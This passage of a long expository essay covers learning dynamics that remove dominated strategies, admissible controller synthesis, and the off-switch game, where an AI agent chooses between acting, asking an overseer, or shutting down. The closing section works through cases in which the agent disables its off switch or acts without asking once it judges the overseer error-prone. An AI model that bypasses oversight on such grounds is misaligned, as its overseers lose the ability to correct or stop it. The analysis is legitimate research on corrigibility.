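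Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extend the strict result to a large family of learning rules. Each rule picks the mixture of strategies with the highest expected score, minus a penalty that keeps the learner from putting everything on the current best strategy. Under every rule in the family, strictly dominated strategies die out, including those that become strictly dominated only after others have died out. Whatever the other players do, a learner who follows such a rule gives up the strategies that are strictly dominated from the start, but the later rounds of elimination require the other players to learn too.

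How quickly a strictly dominated strategy disappears depends on the penalty. Its probability shrinks exponentially under the penalty that leads to the replicator equation and reaches zero in finite time under one based on squared probabilities. Under a logarithmic penalty, it may shrink only in proportion to 1/*t*.

For weak dominance, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove only that either the weakly dominated strategy dies out, or every combination of the others' strategies against which it does worse dies out, or both. In the game between Ann and Bob, D dies out and R stays.

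In the price game, by contrast, learning removes the dominated prices. Suppose both sellers follow the replicator equation and start by asking 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. Prices of 4 and 3 soon become rare, after which 2 does worse than 1 only against a rival who asks 1. As the sellers shift towards 1, they meet such rivals more often, so the disadvantage of asking 2 grows. Both sellers end up asking 1, as iterated admissibility predicts. The outcome therefore depends on whether learning makes the case in which a dominated choice does worse rarer or more common, and the definition of weak dominance doesn't settle that.

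Some models of learning do not eliminate even strictly dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection Against Dominated Strategies*, identify a condition, convex monotonicity, under which all strictly dominated strategies die out from any start at which every strategy is present. The condition requires that if a mixture earns more than some single strategy, the strategies in the mixture grow faster on average than that strategy. If growth rates depend only on current payoffs and the condition fails, strictly dominated strategies survive in some games from a large set of starting points. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* shows that changing strategies in discrete steps can also matter, with an example in which a strategy that is never the best reply survives.

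Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, add random errors of any size to the payoffs that learners observe. Strictly dominated strategies still die out at roughly the same rate as without them, because the errors average out and a steady disadvantage eventually outweighs them. R has no steady disadvantage once D has gone, so this argument gives no reason to expect noisy learners to drop R.

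### Giving old payoffs more weight, or less

R survives because the learner stops getting evidence against it. A learner who gave more weight to early evidence might still eliminate it. Laraki and Mertikopoulos study a second-order rule, in which learners add up payoffs to get a running total, as before, and then add up the running totals to get the score. In effect, this multiplies each payoff by the time since it was received, so the oldest payoffs count most.

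Bob's running total for R is lower than his running total for L by the sum of *d* so far. That sum never shrinks, so once Ann has played D for a while, the log-odds of R keep falling even if she never plays it again. From the same start as before, with *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.4, the log-odds of R are falling at a rate of about 0.49 after one unit of time, and they can never fall more slowly after that. Ten units later, R's share is below half of one per cent, whereas under the replicator equation it stops at 14 per cent.

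Laraki and Mertikopoulos prove that learning rules of second and higher order remove weakly dominated strategies in general, and then remove strictly dominated ones in rounds. This is Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure, which the learners carry out without forming beliefs about each other's payoffs. The probability of playing a strictly dominated strategy also shrinks faster, like e^(−*ct*²) instead of e^(−*ct*).

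The price game illustrates why the rule does not go on to remove weakly dominated strategies in later rounds. Asking 2 earns 1 more than asking 1 against a rival who asks 3 or 4, and 0.5 less against one who asks 1. When second-order learners start with all four prices equally likely, 2 builds a lead over 1 while 3 and 4 are still in play, and the lead keeps growing after those prices disappear. These learners end up asking 2 because of the same long memory that removes R in the other game, whereas learners who follow the replicator equation end up asking 1.

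The result also requires learners to start without momentum, with no running total favouring a strategy before play begins. If two strategies always give the same payoff, even slight initial momentum leads a second-order learner to play one of them all the time. *Inertial game dynamics and applications to constrained optimization* also points out that the second-order rule has no obvious link to gradient ascent, which always moves in the direction of steepest improvement. It is therefore unclear whether the rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in games where a single function tracks every player's gains.

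Most learning models do the opposite and discount old payoffs. If Ann and Bob reduce the weight of past payoffs by 10 per cent per unit of time, their scores stay within limits, so no strategy ever quite disappears, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note of discounted rules in general. Ann keeps playing D about 6 per cent of the time, but Bob gradually forgets the harm that R did him and ends up playing it 36 per cent of the time. Discounting by only 1 per cent is worse. Bob ends up playing R 47 per cent of the time, because Ann plays D so rarely that he has almost no recent evidence against R.

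### Exploration in place of a cautious belief

If both players try every strategy now and then, Ann keeps playing D with positive frequency, so the case in which R does worse never disappears. Exploration therefore has a similar effect to a full-support belief, under which Bob assigns D a positive probability.

Suppose each player explores 2 per cent of the time, ignoring the scores and picking a strategy at random, and otherwise follows the original rule. Ann then plays D at least 1 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of R in Bob's score-based choices keep falling without limit, by at least 0.01 per unit of time. In the end, Bob plays R only when he is exploring. But bringing R down from 14 per cent to 1 per cent of his score-based choices could take about 280 units of time. Exploration also lowers Ann's payoff, since each random D loses her most of the 1 she would have earned from U.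 Halving the rate of exploration roughly halves this loss but doubles the longest time that R's removal could take.

The players could also explore less over time. If the chance of exploring shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, the total pressure on R still grows without limit, though slowly. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², the total is finite and R can survive.

In an evolving population, exploration takes the form of mutation, and newcomers pass on whatever strategy they happen to have. In *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011) report that weakly dominated strategies can keep a share of the population even as the mutation rate approaches zero. This is surprising because permanent mutation keeps every case present, which one might expect to reduce these strategies to almost nothing.

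The game between Ann and Bob shows how this can happen. Imagine one population in Ann's role and another in Bob's, and let a small fraction μ of each switch to a random strategy per unit of time. When μ is small, the share of D settles near (μ/2)/(1 − 2*r*). Selection then removes R at a rate of *r*(1 − *r*) times this share, while mutation adds to R at a rate of μ(1 − 2*r*)/2. Both rates are proportional to μ, so it cancels, leaving

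*r*(1 − *r*) = (1 − 2*r*)².

The solution below one half is about 0.276, so more than a quarter of Bob's population keeps playing R however rare mutations become. The share falls to about 8 per cent if mutations are ten times as common in Ann's population as in Bob's, because only Ann's mutations provide evidence against R, while Bob's keep producing R players. By contrast, Bob can hold a cautious belief whether or not Ann ever plays D.

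Izquierdo and Izquierdo also find that strictly dominated strategies can influence the outcome even after they have nearly disappeared. In their example, two strategies earn the same unless a third, strictly dominated strategy is present. As mutation becomes rarer, the third's share falls to zero, but the division between the other two still depends on how well each does against the third. An analyst who deleted the dominated strategy first would therefore miss what determines that division.

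### How many rounds learning can take

The results so far describe long-run behavior. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, ask how long players take to eliminate strategies that become strictly dominated as others are removed. They consider no-regret algorithms, under which a player's average shortfall from the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero.

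Their test case is a game they call "diamond in the rough". Each player names a number from 1 to *K* and receives it as a payoff, but a player whose number is too far above the other player's loses *c* instead. The payoffs for *K* = 3, leaving out a common scaling factor, are as follows.

| | Bob names 1 | Bob names 2 | Bob names 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann names 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −*c* | 1, −*c* |
| Ann names 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −*c* |
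| Ann names 3 | −*c*, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

At first only Ann's 1 is strictly dominated. Removing it makes Bob's 1 strictly dominated, then Ann's 2, then Bob's 2, and so on. With *K* numbers, this takes 2*K* − 2 removals and leaves both players naming *K*, the best outcome for each.

A learner who adds up all past payoffs gets there slowly. Suppose *c* is 27. Each time Ann names 1, Bob's total for 2 falls another 28 points behind his total for 1. After she stops, the gap closes by only 1 point per round, so Bob needs 28 rounds to make up for each round in which she named 1. Meanwhile he keeps naming 1, and each time he does, Ann's total for 3 falls another 29 points behind her total for 2. The waiting times therefore multiply from one step to the next.

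Wu and colleagues prove this for a family of algorithms that includes exponential weighting in separate rounds. If *c* is at least 3*K*², then with probability at least one quarter, one of the players gives no probability to *K* in any of the first 3^(*K*−2) rounds. With 20 numbers, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if the players learn the exact expected payoff of every action after each round. The dominated numbers eventually disappear, so the result is consistent with the continuous-time theorems. Wu and colleagues add that a rate in continuous time need not correspond to any particular number of rounds.

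A stronger guarantee doesn't help, because regret measures only lost payoff, and a player can have very little of it while still using the wrong actions. Under a no-swap-regret algorithm, a player also could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Average play then approaches a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player can gain by departing from their assigned action. The only exact correlated equilibrium of this game is for both players to name *K*. Yet with *K* and *c* both equal to 10, there is a pattern in which nobody could gain more than a billionth by departing, the players never both name 10, and their total payoff is at most half the maximum. The best algorithm of this kind that Wu and colleagues discuss would need about 10¹³ rounds to guarantee even that precision.

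### Discounting the past to speed up deletion

Wu and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Exp3-DH, in which "DH" stands for diminishing history. Each player sees only a noisy payoff for the action they took. In round *t* the player:

1. picks an action at random with probability *t*^(−*b*), where *b* is between 0 and 1, and otherwise uses exponential weighting
2. divides the observed payoff by the probability of having chosen that action, which corrects for how seldom the player tries it
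3. shrinks all the old scores slightly and adds the corrected payoff to the score of the chosen action.

By round *t*, a payoff from round *s* has a weight of about (*s*/*t*)^β. With β = 20, a payoff from halfway through the history has about a millionth of the weight of a new one, so early losses no longer deter the player from choosing an action. Random choices become less frequent slowly. With *b* = 1/3, the player still chooses at random 1 per cent of the time after a million rounds.

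When all players use Exp3-DH, they stop playing iteratively *strictly* dominated actions, except with small probability, within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. Each further step of elimination multiplies the main term of the bound on this number by (1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1+β)), where Δ is the smallest payoff gap between a dominated action and the one that dominates it. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 37, this factor is about 1.12, and 37 further steps multiply the main term by about 72. Without discounting, the factor would be 81 at every step.

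Wu and colleagues compared Exp3-DH with five other algorithms, adding random noise to the payoffs. In a game with 20 numbers and *c* = 40, the other five completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 steps in 100 million rounds, while Exp3-DH got much further. They also simulated a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. Low prices drive out the sellers of good cars, which lowers what buyers will pay, and so on until trade stops. Exp3-DH reached this collapse faster than the others with both 50 and 200 sellers. As in the price game, efficient deletion is not always good for the players.

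The guarantee assumes that everyone uses the same algorithm. The experiments also set β close to the number of deletion steps, which a player in an unfamiliar game would not know. Wu and colleagues suggest using the total number of actions instead, which is safe but slower.

The proof also does not cover weak dominance. In the car market, Wu and colleagues charge sellers a small cost for listing a car they fail to sell, and note that without this cost they would need weak dominance and a rule for breaking ties. In the game between Ann and Bob, the discounting that speeds up strict deletion would also erase the early evidence against R. Only continued exploration would replace that evidence, and the proof does not show that it would replace enough.

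### Learning an equilibrium without dominated actions

Wang and colleagues use repeated best replies to find one combination of actions that survives iterated strict dominance. They also ask how players can learn an equilibrium made up only of surviving actions. Low regret does not ensure that they will. The average play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Wang and colleagues cite one such equilibrium that consists entirely of strictly dominated actions.

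Their solution is to start from a combination of actions that survives iterated elimination and stay with surviving actions. A best reply to surviving actions also survives, so if the other players keep to such actions, every iteratively dominated action still does worse. The players use exponential weighting, with large adjustments at first. They take turns exploring, each trying every action while the others hold their strategies fixed. At the end, they delete any action whose probability is tiny.

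The table gives upper bounds on the number of trials, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. *N* is the number of players, *A* the number of actions each has, *L* the number of deletion rounds, Δ the payoff gap required for dominance, ε the most a player can gain by deviating from the equilibrium, and ζ the share of play that may still go to dominated actions.

| Goal | Bound | With *N* = *A* = *L* = 10 and the rest at 0.1 |
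|---|---|---|
| One surviving combination, by repeated best replies | *LNA*/Δ² | 100,000 |
| Play mostly on surviving actions, by Exp3-DH | *L*^1.5 *N*³ *A*^1.5 / (ζ³Δ³) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium of surviving actions | *LNA*/Δ² + *NA*/ε² | 110,000 |
| Correlated equilibrium of surviving actions | *LNA*/Δ² + *NA*²/min(ε², Δ²) | 200,000 |

Exp3-DH may do better in practice than its bound, but the bound for repeated best replies grows more slowly in every respect. Wang and colleagues also prove that any method of finding a surviving combination needs at least on the order of *NA*/Δ² trials, even when deletion takes at most two rounds.

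Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium takes about *A*/ε² trials if dominance is ignored, and taking turns to explore multiplies this by the number of players. The players don't have to communicate during the game, but they must agree on a timetable beforehand, which strangers or rivals might not do.

All these bounds are for *strict* dominance by a margin of at least Δ. Bob's R is no worse than L when Ann plays U, so it passes the test however many trials the players run. To remove R, Bob would have to compare the payoffs of L and R when Ann plays D, even if she has stopped playing it.

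## Choosing when the other party is neither rational nor hostile

A designer who can describe the whole game in advance can find a dominated strategy before playing it, whereas Bob had to learn from experience. In reactive synthesis, computer scientists write a goal in a formal language, and an algorithm constructs a controller to achieve it. The controller might be a program that guides a robot or schedules a computer's tasks.

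The controller plays a game on a graph against its environment, which is whatever else can change the state, such as a person or another program. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses which arrow to follow out of it. A strategy specifies a move after every possible history, and the goal determines which of the resulting plays succeed.

The classical approach is to look for a winning strategy, which succeeds whatever the environment does, even if it is hostile. Often no such strategy exists. In an example from *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024), a robot has to move a box to a goal while a person can reach into the workspace and move it away again. An algorithm that searches only for winning strategies produces no strategy for this robot, even though it would be better for the robot to try.

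### Admissible strategies on a graph

When a play can only succeed or fail, one strategy weakly dominates another if it succeeds against everything the other succeeds against, and against something else too. Berwanger extended weak dominance and its iteration to endless games on graphs in 2007. Players in such games have infinitely many strategies, so deleting the dominated ones could leave none, as it did when Ann could name any whole number. Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013), in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, report that deletion stops after finitely many rounds and always leaves each player a strategy if the goals are omega-regular, which roughly means that a machine with finite memory can check them.

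A state's value to a player is 1 if the player has a winning strategy from there, −1 if the player cannot win even with everyone's help, and 0 otherwise. An admissible strategy never moves to a state of lower value.

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) illustrate this in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* with a three-state graph. The first player has to visit *s*₂ infinitely often, and the second has to visit *s*₁ infinitely often.

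| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | First player | *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ |
| *s*₂ | Second player | *s*₁, *s*₃ |
| *s*₃ | Nobody has a choice | *s*₃ |

Neither player has a winning strategy, because either can make both lose by moving to *s*₃. For both players, *s*₁ and *s*₂ have value 0 and *s*₃ has value −1, so no admissible strategy moves to *s*₃. The second player's only admissible strategy is therefore to always return to *s*₁.

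The first player has more freedom. Staying at *s*₁ for ten turns before moving on is admissible, but staying forever is not. Staying forever fails whatever the second player does, whereas repeatedly moving to *s*₂ succeeds if the second player keeps returning. So if both play admissibly, both succeed, although neither could guarantee success alone.

### Assume-admissible synthesis

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur turn this reasoning into a rule for building systems out of several components, each with its own goal. Under assume-admissible synthesis, each component needs a strategy that

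- is admissible for the component's own goal
- succeeds against every combination of admissible strategies that the other components might use.

If every component has a strategy that meets both conditions, every component succeeds. The first condition makes each strategy admissible, so the others' guarantees cover it. A strategy that met only the second condition might be inadmissible, and the others would then have no guarantee against it.

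Neither condition depends on which strategies the other components use. Separate teams can therefore choose a strategy for each component without consulting each other, and any combination will work. If some components later switch to different admissible strategies, the rest still succeed.

Equilibrium-based rules generally lack this property. In an example from Brenguier and colleagues, a scheduler receives requests for two tasks. It must run task 1 either one or three rounds after a request and task 2 exactly three rounds after, and it may never run both at once. The environment must keep requesting both tasks but may not repeat a request until the scheduler has granted it. Neither side has a winning strategy, because the scheduler could refuse every request and the environment could request both tasks constantly.

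Most of the earlier rules accept a solution in which the two sides follow one exact sequence of requests and grants, and each sabotages the other at the first departure from it. Such a solution makes little sense if the environment is a device driver asking an operating system for processor time. Under the assume-admissible rule, the scheduler can respond to whatever requests arrive. If both tasks are requested at once, it runs task 1 in the next round, which leaves the third round free for task 2. Otherwise it runs each task three rounds after the request. The admissible environments are exactly those that wait for their grants and keep making requests, and this strategy works against all of them.

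Under an older rule, the controller needs to achieve its goal only if the environment achieves its own. A scheduler could satisfy this rule by refusing every request, since the environment would then fail. But refusing everything is not admissible, because it meets the scheduler's goal only if no requests arrive, and the strategy above would also succeed in that case.

Deciding whether such strategies exist takes polynomial time if each component's goal is to visit some set of states infinitely often, as in the three-state graph. The problem is PSPACE-complete for the broader class of Muller goals, which can depend in any way on which states are visited infinitely often. The memory needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the known methods can take exponential time.

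The rule uses one round of deletion, which is sometimes too few. In a game from the 2013 study by Brenguier and colleagues, each player must avoid a particular state. The first player can make a move that always loses or pass the turn to the second. The second can return play to the start or send it to the state the first must avoid. One round deletes the first player's losing move but neither of the second player's moves, so the first has no strategy that succeeds against every admissible strategy of the second. In the next round, the second player can rely on the first to avoid the losing move, so returning play to the start is safe. Sending play to the first player's bad state is risky, because once the first player has lost, they have no reason to avoid moves that hurt the second. The second round therefore deletes that move.

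What counts as success also affects which strategies are admissible. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) extends the theory to simultaneous moves and random choices. Suppose two players call heads or tails in each round, and the first player succeeds once the calls match. Random calls eventually match with probability one against any opponent, so they weakly dominate always calling heads if success with probability one is enough. If success must be certain, always calling heads weakly dominates random calls, because it is certain to succeed against some opponents, while random calls could fail for ever against any opponent.

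Assume-admissible synthesis requires the designer to specify every other component's goal correctly and to have reason to expect those components to play admissibly. That expectation is plausible for software built to a specification, but much less so for people, given how often the students in Kagel and Levin's auctions bid above their own values.

### Trying without knowing the other party's goal

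Muvvala and Lahijanian require neither. They assume that the robot has a task it can finish in finite time and that each of its actions has a cost. The person may be hostile, helpful or anything in between. The graph then divides into three regions:

- winning, where the robot can guarantee to finish
- pending, where it can finish only if the person's moves allow it
- losing, where it cannot finish whatever the person does.

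Admissibility gives little guidance in the pending region, because every move that stays in the region belongs to some admissible strategy. Even doing nothing is admissible for a while, as long as the robot eventually makes an attempt. Muvvala and Lahijanian therefore rank the admissible strategies, and call those that follow the ranking admissibly rational:

1. In the winning region, the robot minimises the cost it can guarantee. If several strategies do this, it uses one that costs least when the person cooperates.
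2. In the pending region, it keeps out of the losing region whatever the person does, while leaving open a way to finish.
3. If it cannot do that either, it assumes that the person will avoid moves that make the task impossible, and prepares for the worst of the person's other moves.

The robot can always follow one of these rules, and an algorithm can find the strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game. The third rule assumes only that the person will refrain from ruining the task, which is a far weaker assumption than rationality.

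In the first case study, a robot arm has to dry an object, B1, at location L2 or L8. It must then place B1 next to one of two other objects, at L0 and L1 or at L6 and L7. A person can move objects within two regions, L0 to L2 and L6 to L9. The robot cannot reach L9, so it permanently loses anything the person puts there.

The robot has no winning strategy, and at first it cannot keep the task achievable, because the person could move B1 to L9 before the robot gets to it. The robot therefore goes to pick up B1, relying on the person not to do this. Once it holds B1, it can prevent the loss by putting B1 down at L2, from where the person can move it only to L0 or L1. It then waits for a chance to finish the task. The game had 22,545 states, and the slowest of the four computations took about 24 seconds.

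The third rule also allowed the robot to begin with another object, B0, in the hope that the person would move B1 to the drying place at L8. Muvvala and Lahijanian acknowledge that the robot can be overly optimistic when it has to rely on hope. They describe its behaviour as arguably human-like, but the case study doesn't measure how often people help, hinder or ignore a robot in this position.

The second case study is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which the result depends heavily on how the designer states the goal. If the robot has to win, a draw counts as failure, so the second rule never applies and the robot has to rely on the opponent's mistakes. It has no reason to defend itself, because a draw is no better than a loss, and when the opponent starts in the centre, almost every reply counts as equally good. If a draw is acceptable, the robot has a strategy that never loses,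 and it chooses moves that also lead to a quick win if the opponent makes a mistake.

### Why plain admissibility can be too optimistic

When only success or failure matters, an admissible strategy never gives up a guaranteed success. Work on best-effort strategies, which keep the best prospect available after every history, starts from the same idea. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that best-effort strategies always exist, and that when winning strategies exist, the best-effort strategies are exactly those. If the environment's cooperation makes success enforceable, a best-effort strategy then enforces it.

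Costs change this. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, give an exact test for admissibility when the controller wants to reach a goal as cheaply as possible. After a history *h*, let

- *G(h)* be the lowest total cost that the controller can guarantee
- *B(h, σ)* be the total cost of strategy σ if the environment cooperates fully
- *W(h, σ)* be its total cost if the environment does its worst.

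The cost of a play that never reaches the goal is infinite. A strategy σ is admissible exactly when, at every one of the controller's turns that it could reach, either

*B(h, σ)* < *G(h)*, or

*B(h, σ)* = *W(h, σ)* = *G(h)*, and no strategy that guarantees *G(h)* would cost less with cooperation.

The first condition sets no limit on *W*. In one example, a robot on a grid can take a short route that reaches its goal within 5 moves if another agent keeps out of the way, or a longer route that guarantees arrival within 12. The short route might never get the robot to its goal, but it is still admissible. The longer route can't dominate it, because 5 is less than 12 and the short route is therefore better when the other agent keeps out of the way.

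A robot arm has a similar choice between two admissible strategies. It can complete its task by placing a box where only it can reach, or save energy by using an area it shares with a person. There, the person could move the box to a forbidden place and make the robot fail.

As a remedy, Muvvala and colleagues propose *admissible winning* strategies, which are admissible strategies that never leave the winning region once they are in it. The robot on the grid must then take the longer route if it is allowed 12 moves. If it is allowed only 5, it has no guaranteed win to preserve and may try the short route. In the winning region, this restores the caution that is automatic when the number of moves doesn't matter.

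With costs, the controller also has to remember what it has passed up. If it has turned down a guaranteed total of 12 to try for a lower total, it must keep some chance of finishing below 12, because otherwise it would have done at least as well by taking the guarantee. The algorithm in this companion paper therefore unrolls the graph into a tree of all the plays within an energy budget, and this tree can be far larger than the graph.

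### Finding out how much the other party helps

A controller can also watch what the environment does. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, consider a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. A hostile environment could open each door only when the robot is far away. But under the usual rule, the robot could stop cleaning altogether if even one door stayed closed permanently, and it could block a door itself to bring this about.

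Krishna and colleagues allow only strategies that leave the environment free to open every door. They define an environment as non-adversarial if the same doors keep opening whatever strategy the robot uses and if, under any fixed strategy, there is some limit, unknown to the robot, on how long each of these doors stays shut.

Before it starts, the robot computes a strategy for every possible set of working doors, or 1,024 strategies for ten doors. As it runs, it uses the openings so far to estimate how likely each door is to keep opening, and picks among its strategies at random, favouring those that fit the estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the robot settles on the strategy that visits as many rooms as the working doors allow. In theory this can take exponentially long, but in their tests it took at most a few hundred steps.

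This environment has no known goal and does not have to play well, but the conditions rule out some of the ways a person might react to the robot. If someone permanently shut a door after the robot bumped into them, the first condition would fail, because which doors kept opening would depend on what the robot did. The approach therefore suits doors, timetables and other people's routines better than a person who is forming an opinion of the robot.

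### Unequal assumptions about other agents

Sometimes the designer knows more about the other agents than they know about each other. In *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) take the point of view of one agent, the protagonist, which attributes a goal to each of the other agents and a set of rules to the world they share. The protagonist assumes that the others know these rules but know nothing about each other's goals or the protagonist's.

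Aminof and colleagues say that iterated admissibility does not apply here because the assumptions are unequal. An agent that knows none of the others' goals cannot carry out the second round of deletion, because it cannot tell which of their strategies the first round removed.

Their method builds up the assumptions in layers instead. The protagonist first works out which plays are possible if each of the other agents uses a strategy that guarantees its own goal, whatever the remaining agents do. A play is consistent with such a strategy if it achieves the agent's goal and the agent could still guarantee that goal at every point in the play. For example, if a delivery robot must return to its depot and could get stuck behind a door that others can lock, the protagonist can assume it won't go through that door. The protagonist then looks for a strategy that achieves its own goal in all the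 remaining plays.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so solving it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the goals. This is no worse than ordinary synthesis with a single environment. The method also allows further layers of knowledge about goals, as long as they aren't circular. For example, the other agents might know the protagonist's goal without knowing that the protagonist knows theirs.

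The layers suit agents with unequal information, but they require more of the other agents than admissibility does. Each of those agents must have a goal it can guarantee without help and must use a strategy that guarantees it. In the three-state graph, neither player has such a strategy, so the layered method could not start, but assume-admissible synthesis succeeds.

### What one round secures on its own

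The first player in that graph should not move to *s*₃ or stay at *s*₁ for ever, even if they know nothing about the second player. Both rules follow from the graph and the first player's goal. If the second player keeps returning to *s*₁, the first player succeeds by following these rules. If the second player always moves to *s*₃, the first player fails whatever strategy they use.

The same holds for other omega-regular goals in games where players take turns and see every move. An admissible strategy always exists, and it never gives up a guarantee of success or the last chance of it. If costs matter too, the designer must require the strategy to stay in the winning region, which also assumes nothing about the other party. Anything further, such as relying on the second player to return, needs evidence about how that player behaves.

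Even this first round requires the designer to state the controller's goal correctly and list every move the other party can make. If the robot arm's designer had left L9 off the graph, the algorithm would have treated B1 as safe where it was, and the robot would have had no reason to pick it up first.

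## Guiding an agent that is unsure of its reward and has fallible overseers

The designer of the robot arm had to state its goal correctly. For many tasks nobody can do this, and an agent that pursues a badly stated goal may do harm without choosing a dominated option. One response is to leave the agent unsure of its goal. The agent then has several reward hypotheses, or candidates for what it should achieve, and an overseer whose approvals and refusals are evidence about which one is true.

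### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this situation to a single decision. The agent has an action in mind, and it can

- act at once, bypassing the overseer, for example by disabling its off switch
- ask, which means announcing the action and waiting while the overseer either allows it or switches the agent off
- stop, which means switching itself off.

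Stopping is worth 0 to the overseer, and the action is worth *u*. The overseer knows *u* but cannot simply write it down for the agent. The agent aims to maximize the overseer's payoff but has only a belief about *u*.

Suppose *u* is either 1 or −1, and the overseer is sound, meaning that she allows a good action and blocks a bad one.

| | Action is good | Action is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 |
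| Ask | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Asking weakly dominates both acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same answer by comparing expected payoffs. If the action is bad with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 − *p* for asking, 1 − 2*p* for acting and 0 for stopping, so asking beats the next best option by the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. They prove that if the overseer is sound, asking is at least as good as the alternatives for any belief about *u*, and strictly better if the agent thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

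An agent gains more from asking when it is more uncertain. If the agent's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, asking a sound overseer adds about 0.004 to the expected payoff when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.396 when it is 2.

The result requires the overseer's decision to be connected to *u*. If she pressed the switch at random, asking her would amount to choosing randomly between acting and stopping, which is never better than the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an overseer to lightning.

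An agent that is certain the action is good has *p* = 0, so acting and asking tie at 1 and the agent may disable its switch. A second layer of beliefs corrects this. Suppose the action is good in the primary layer and bad in the second. The payoff lists are then (1, −1) for acting, (1, 0) for asking and (0, 0) for stopping, so the agent asks. But this example is as favourable to layered beliefs as possible, because asking carries no penalty and the overseer never makes a mistake.

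### An overseer who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler, alone, to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler could not tell good driving from bad. Most overseers are better judges than a toddler, but all of them sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones.

| | Good, overseer sound | Good, overseer errs | Bad, overseer sound | Bad, overseer errs |
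|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, distinguish the same four cases. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they compare expected payoffs and do not use iterated admissibility. The calculations below with dominance and layers therefore apply the earlier definitions to this table and are not results from either paper.

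Admissibility left only asking when the overseer was sound, but all three options are admissible when she can err. Acting is the only best option if the action is good and she errs, and stopping is the only best option if the action is bad and she errs. Asking is best under any belief that makes a bad action judged correctly more probable than a good action judged wrongly, and a good action judged correctly more probable than a bad action judged wrongly.

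Ordinary probabilities do settle it. If the overseer errs with probability ε whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − ε) − *p*ε = 1 − *p* − ε.

Asking the overseer is worth more than acting if *p*, the probability that the action is bad, is greater than her error rate ε, and worth more than stopping if *p* is less than 1 − ε. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 10 and 90 per cent. If the agent is less likely to be wrong in acting than she is in judging the action, it should act without asking her.

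Wängberg and colleagues allow the gains, the losses and the two error rates to differ. The reasoning in their proof implies that acting is better than asking when

P(good) · P(errs | good) · average gain > P(bad) · P(sound | bad) · average harm.

The agent should ask when the expected harm that correct blocks would prevent exceeds the expected loss from wrongly blocked actions. If a bad action loses 9, a good one gains 1 and the overseer errs 10 per cent of the time, the agent should ask once the probability *p* that the action is bad exceeds about 1.2 per cent. It is therefore worth asking a fallible overseer about an action that could do serious harm, even if the agent is fairly confident that the action is good.

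Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model an overseer who errs less when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means noisier decisions. At β = 1, she makes the wrong decision 27 per cent of the time if *u* is 1 or −1, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it is 5 or −5. When the agent's belief about *u* is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

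advantage of asking = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope is the rate at which the overseer's probability of allowing the action rises with *u*, and a correction is a decision by her that overrides what the agent would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of having corrections depend on *u*, and it is larger the less the agent knows about *u*. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random.

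In this model, overseers' errors are small and fall on both sides of the right answer, which is a generous assumption. The bidders who kept bidding above their values, even after losing money, mostly erred in one direction.

If the agent knows only a range for the error rate, it needs one of the rules for choosing with several beliefs, and these rules can lead to different choices. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and ε lies between 0.05 and 0.3. Acting is then worth 0.6, and asking is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Under the worst-case rule, the agent acts because asking could be worth only 0.5, so guarding against the worst overseer leads it to avoid oversight. Under the regret rule, it asks, because asking falls short of the better option by at most 0.1, while acting can fall short by 0.15.

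### Deleting the overseer's mistakes

Iterated admissibility appears to restore the case for asking if the overseer is treated as a player with the same payoffs as the agent. Allowing a good action then weakly dominates blocking it, since allowing is better if the agent asks and makes no difference otherwise. Blocking a bad action weakly dominates allowing it for the same reason. The first round therefore deletes both kinds of overseer mistake and none of the agent's options. In the remaining cases, the overseer allows a good action or blocks a bad one, so in the second round asking weakly dominates both acting without asking and stopping.

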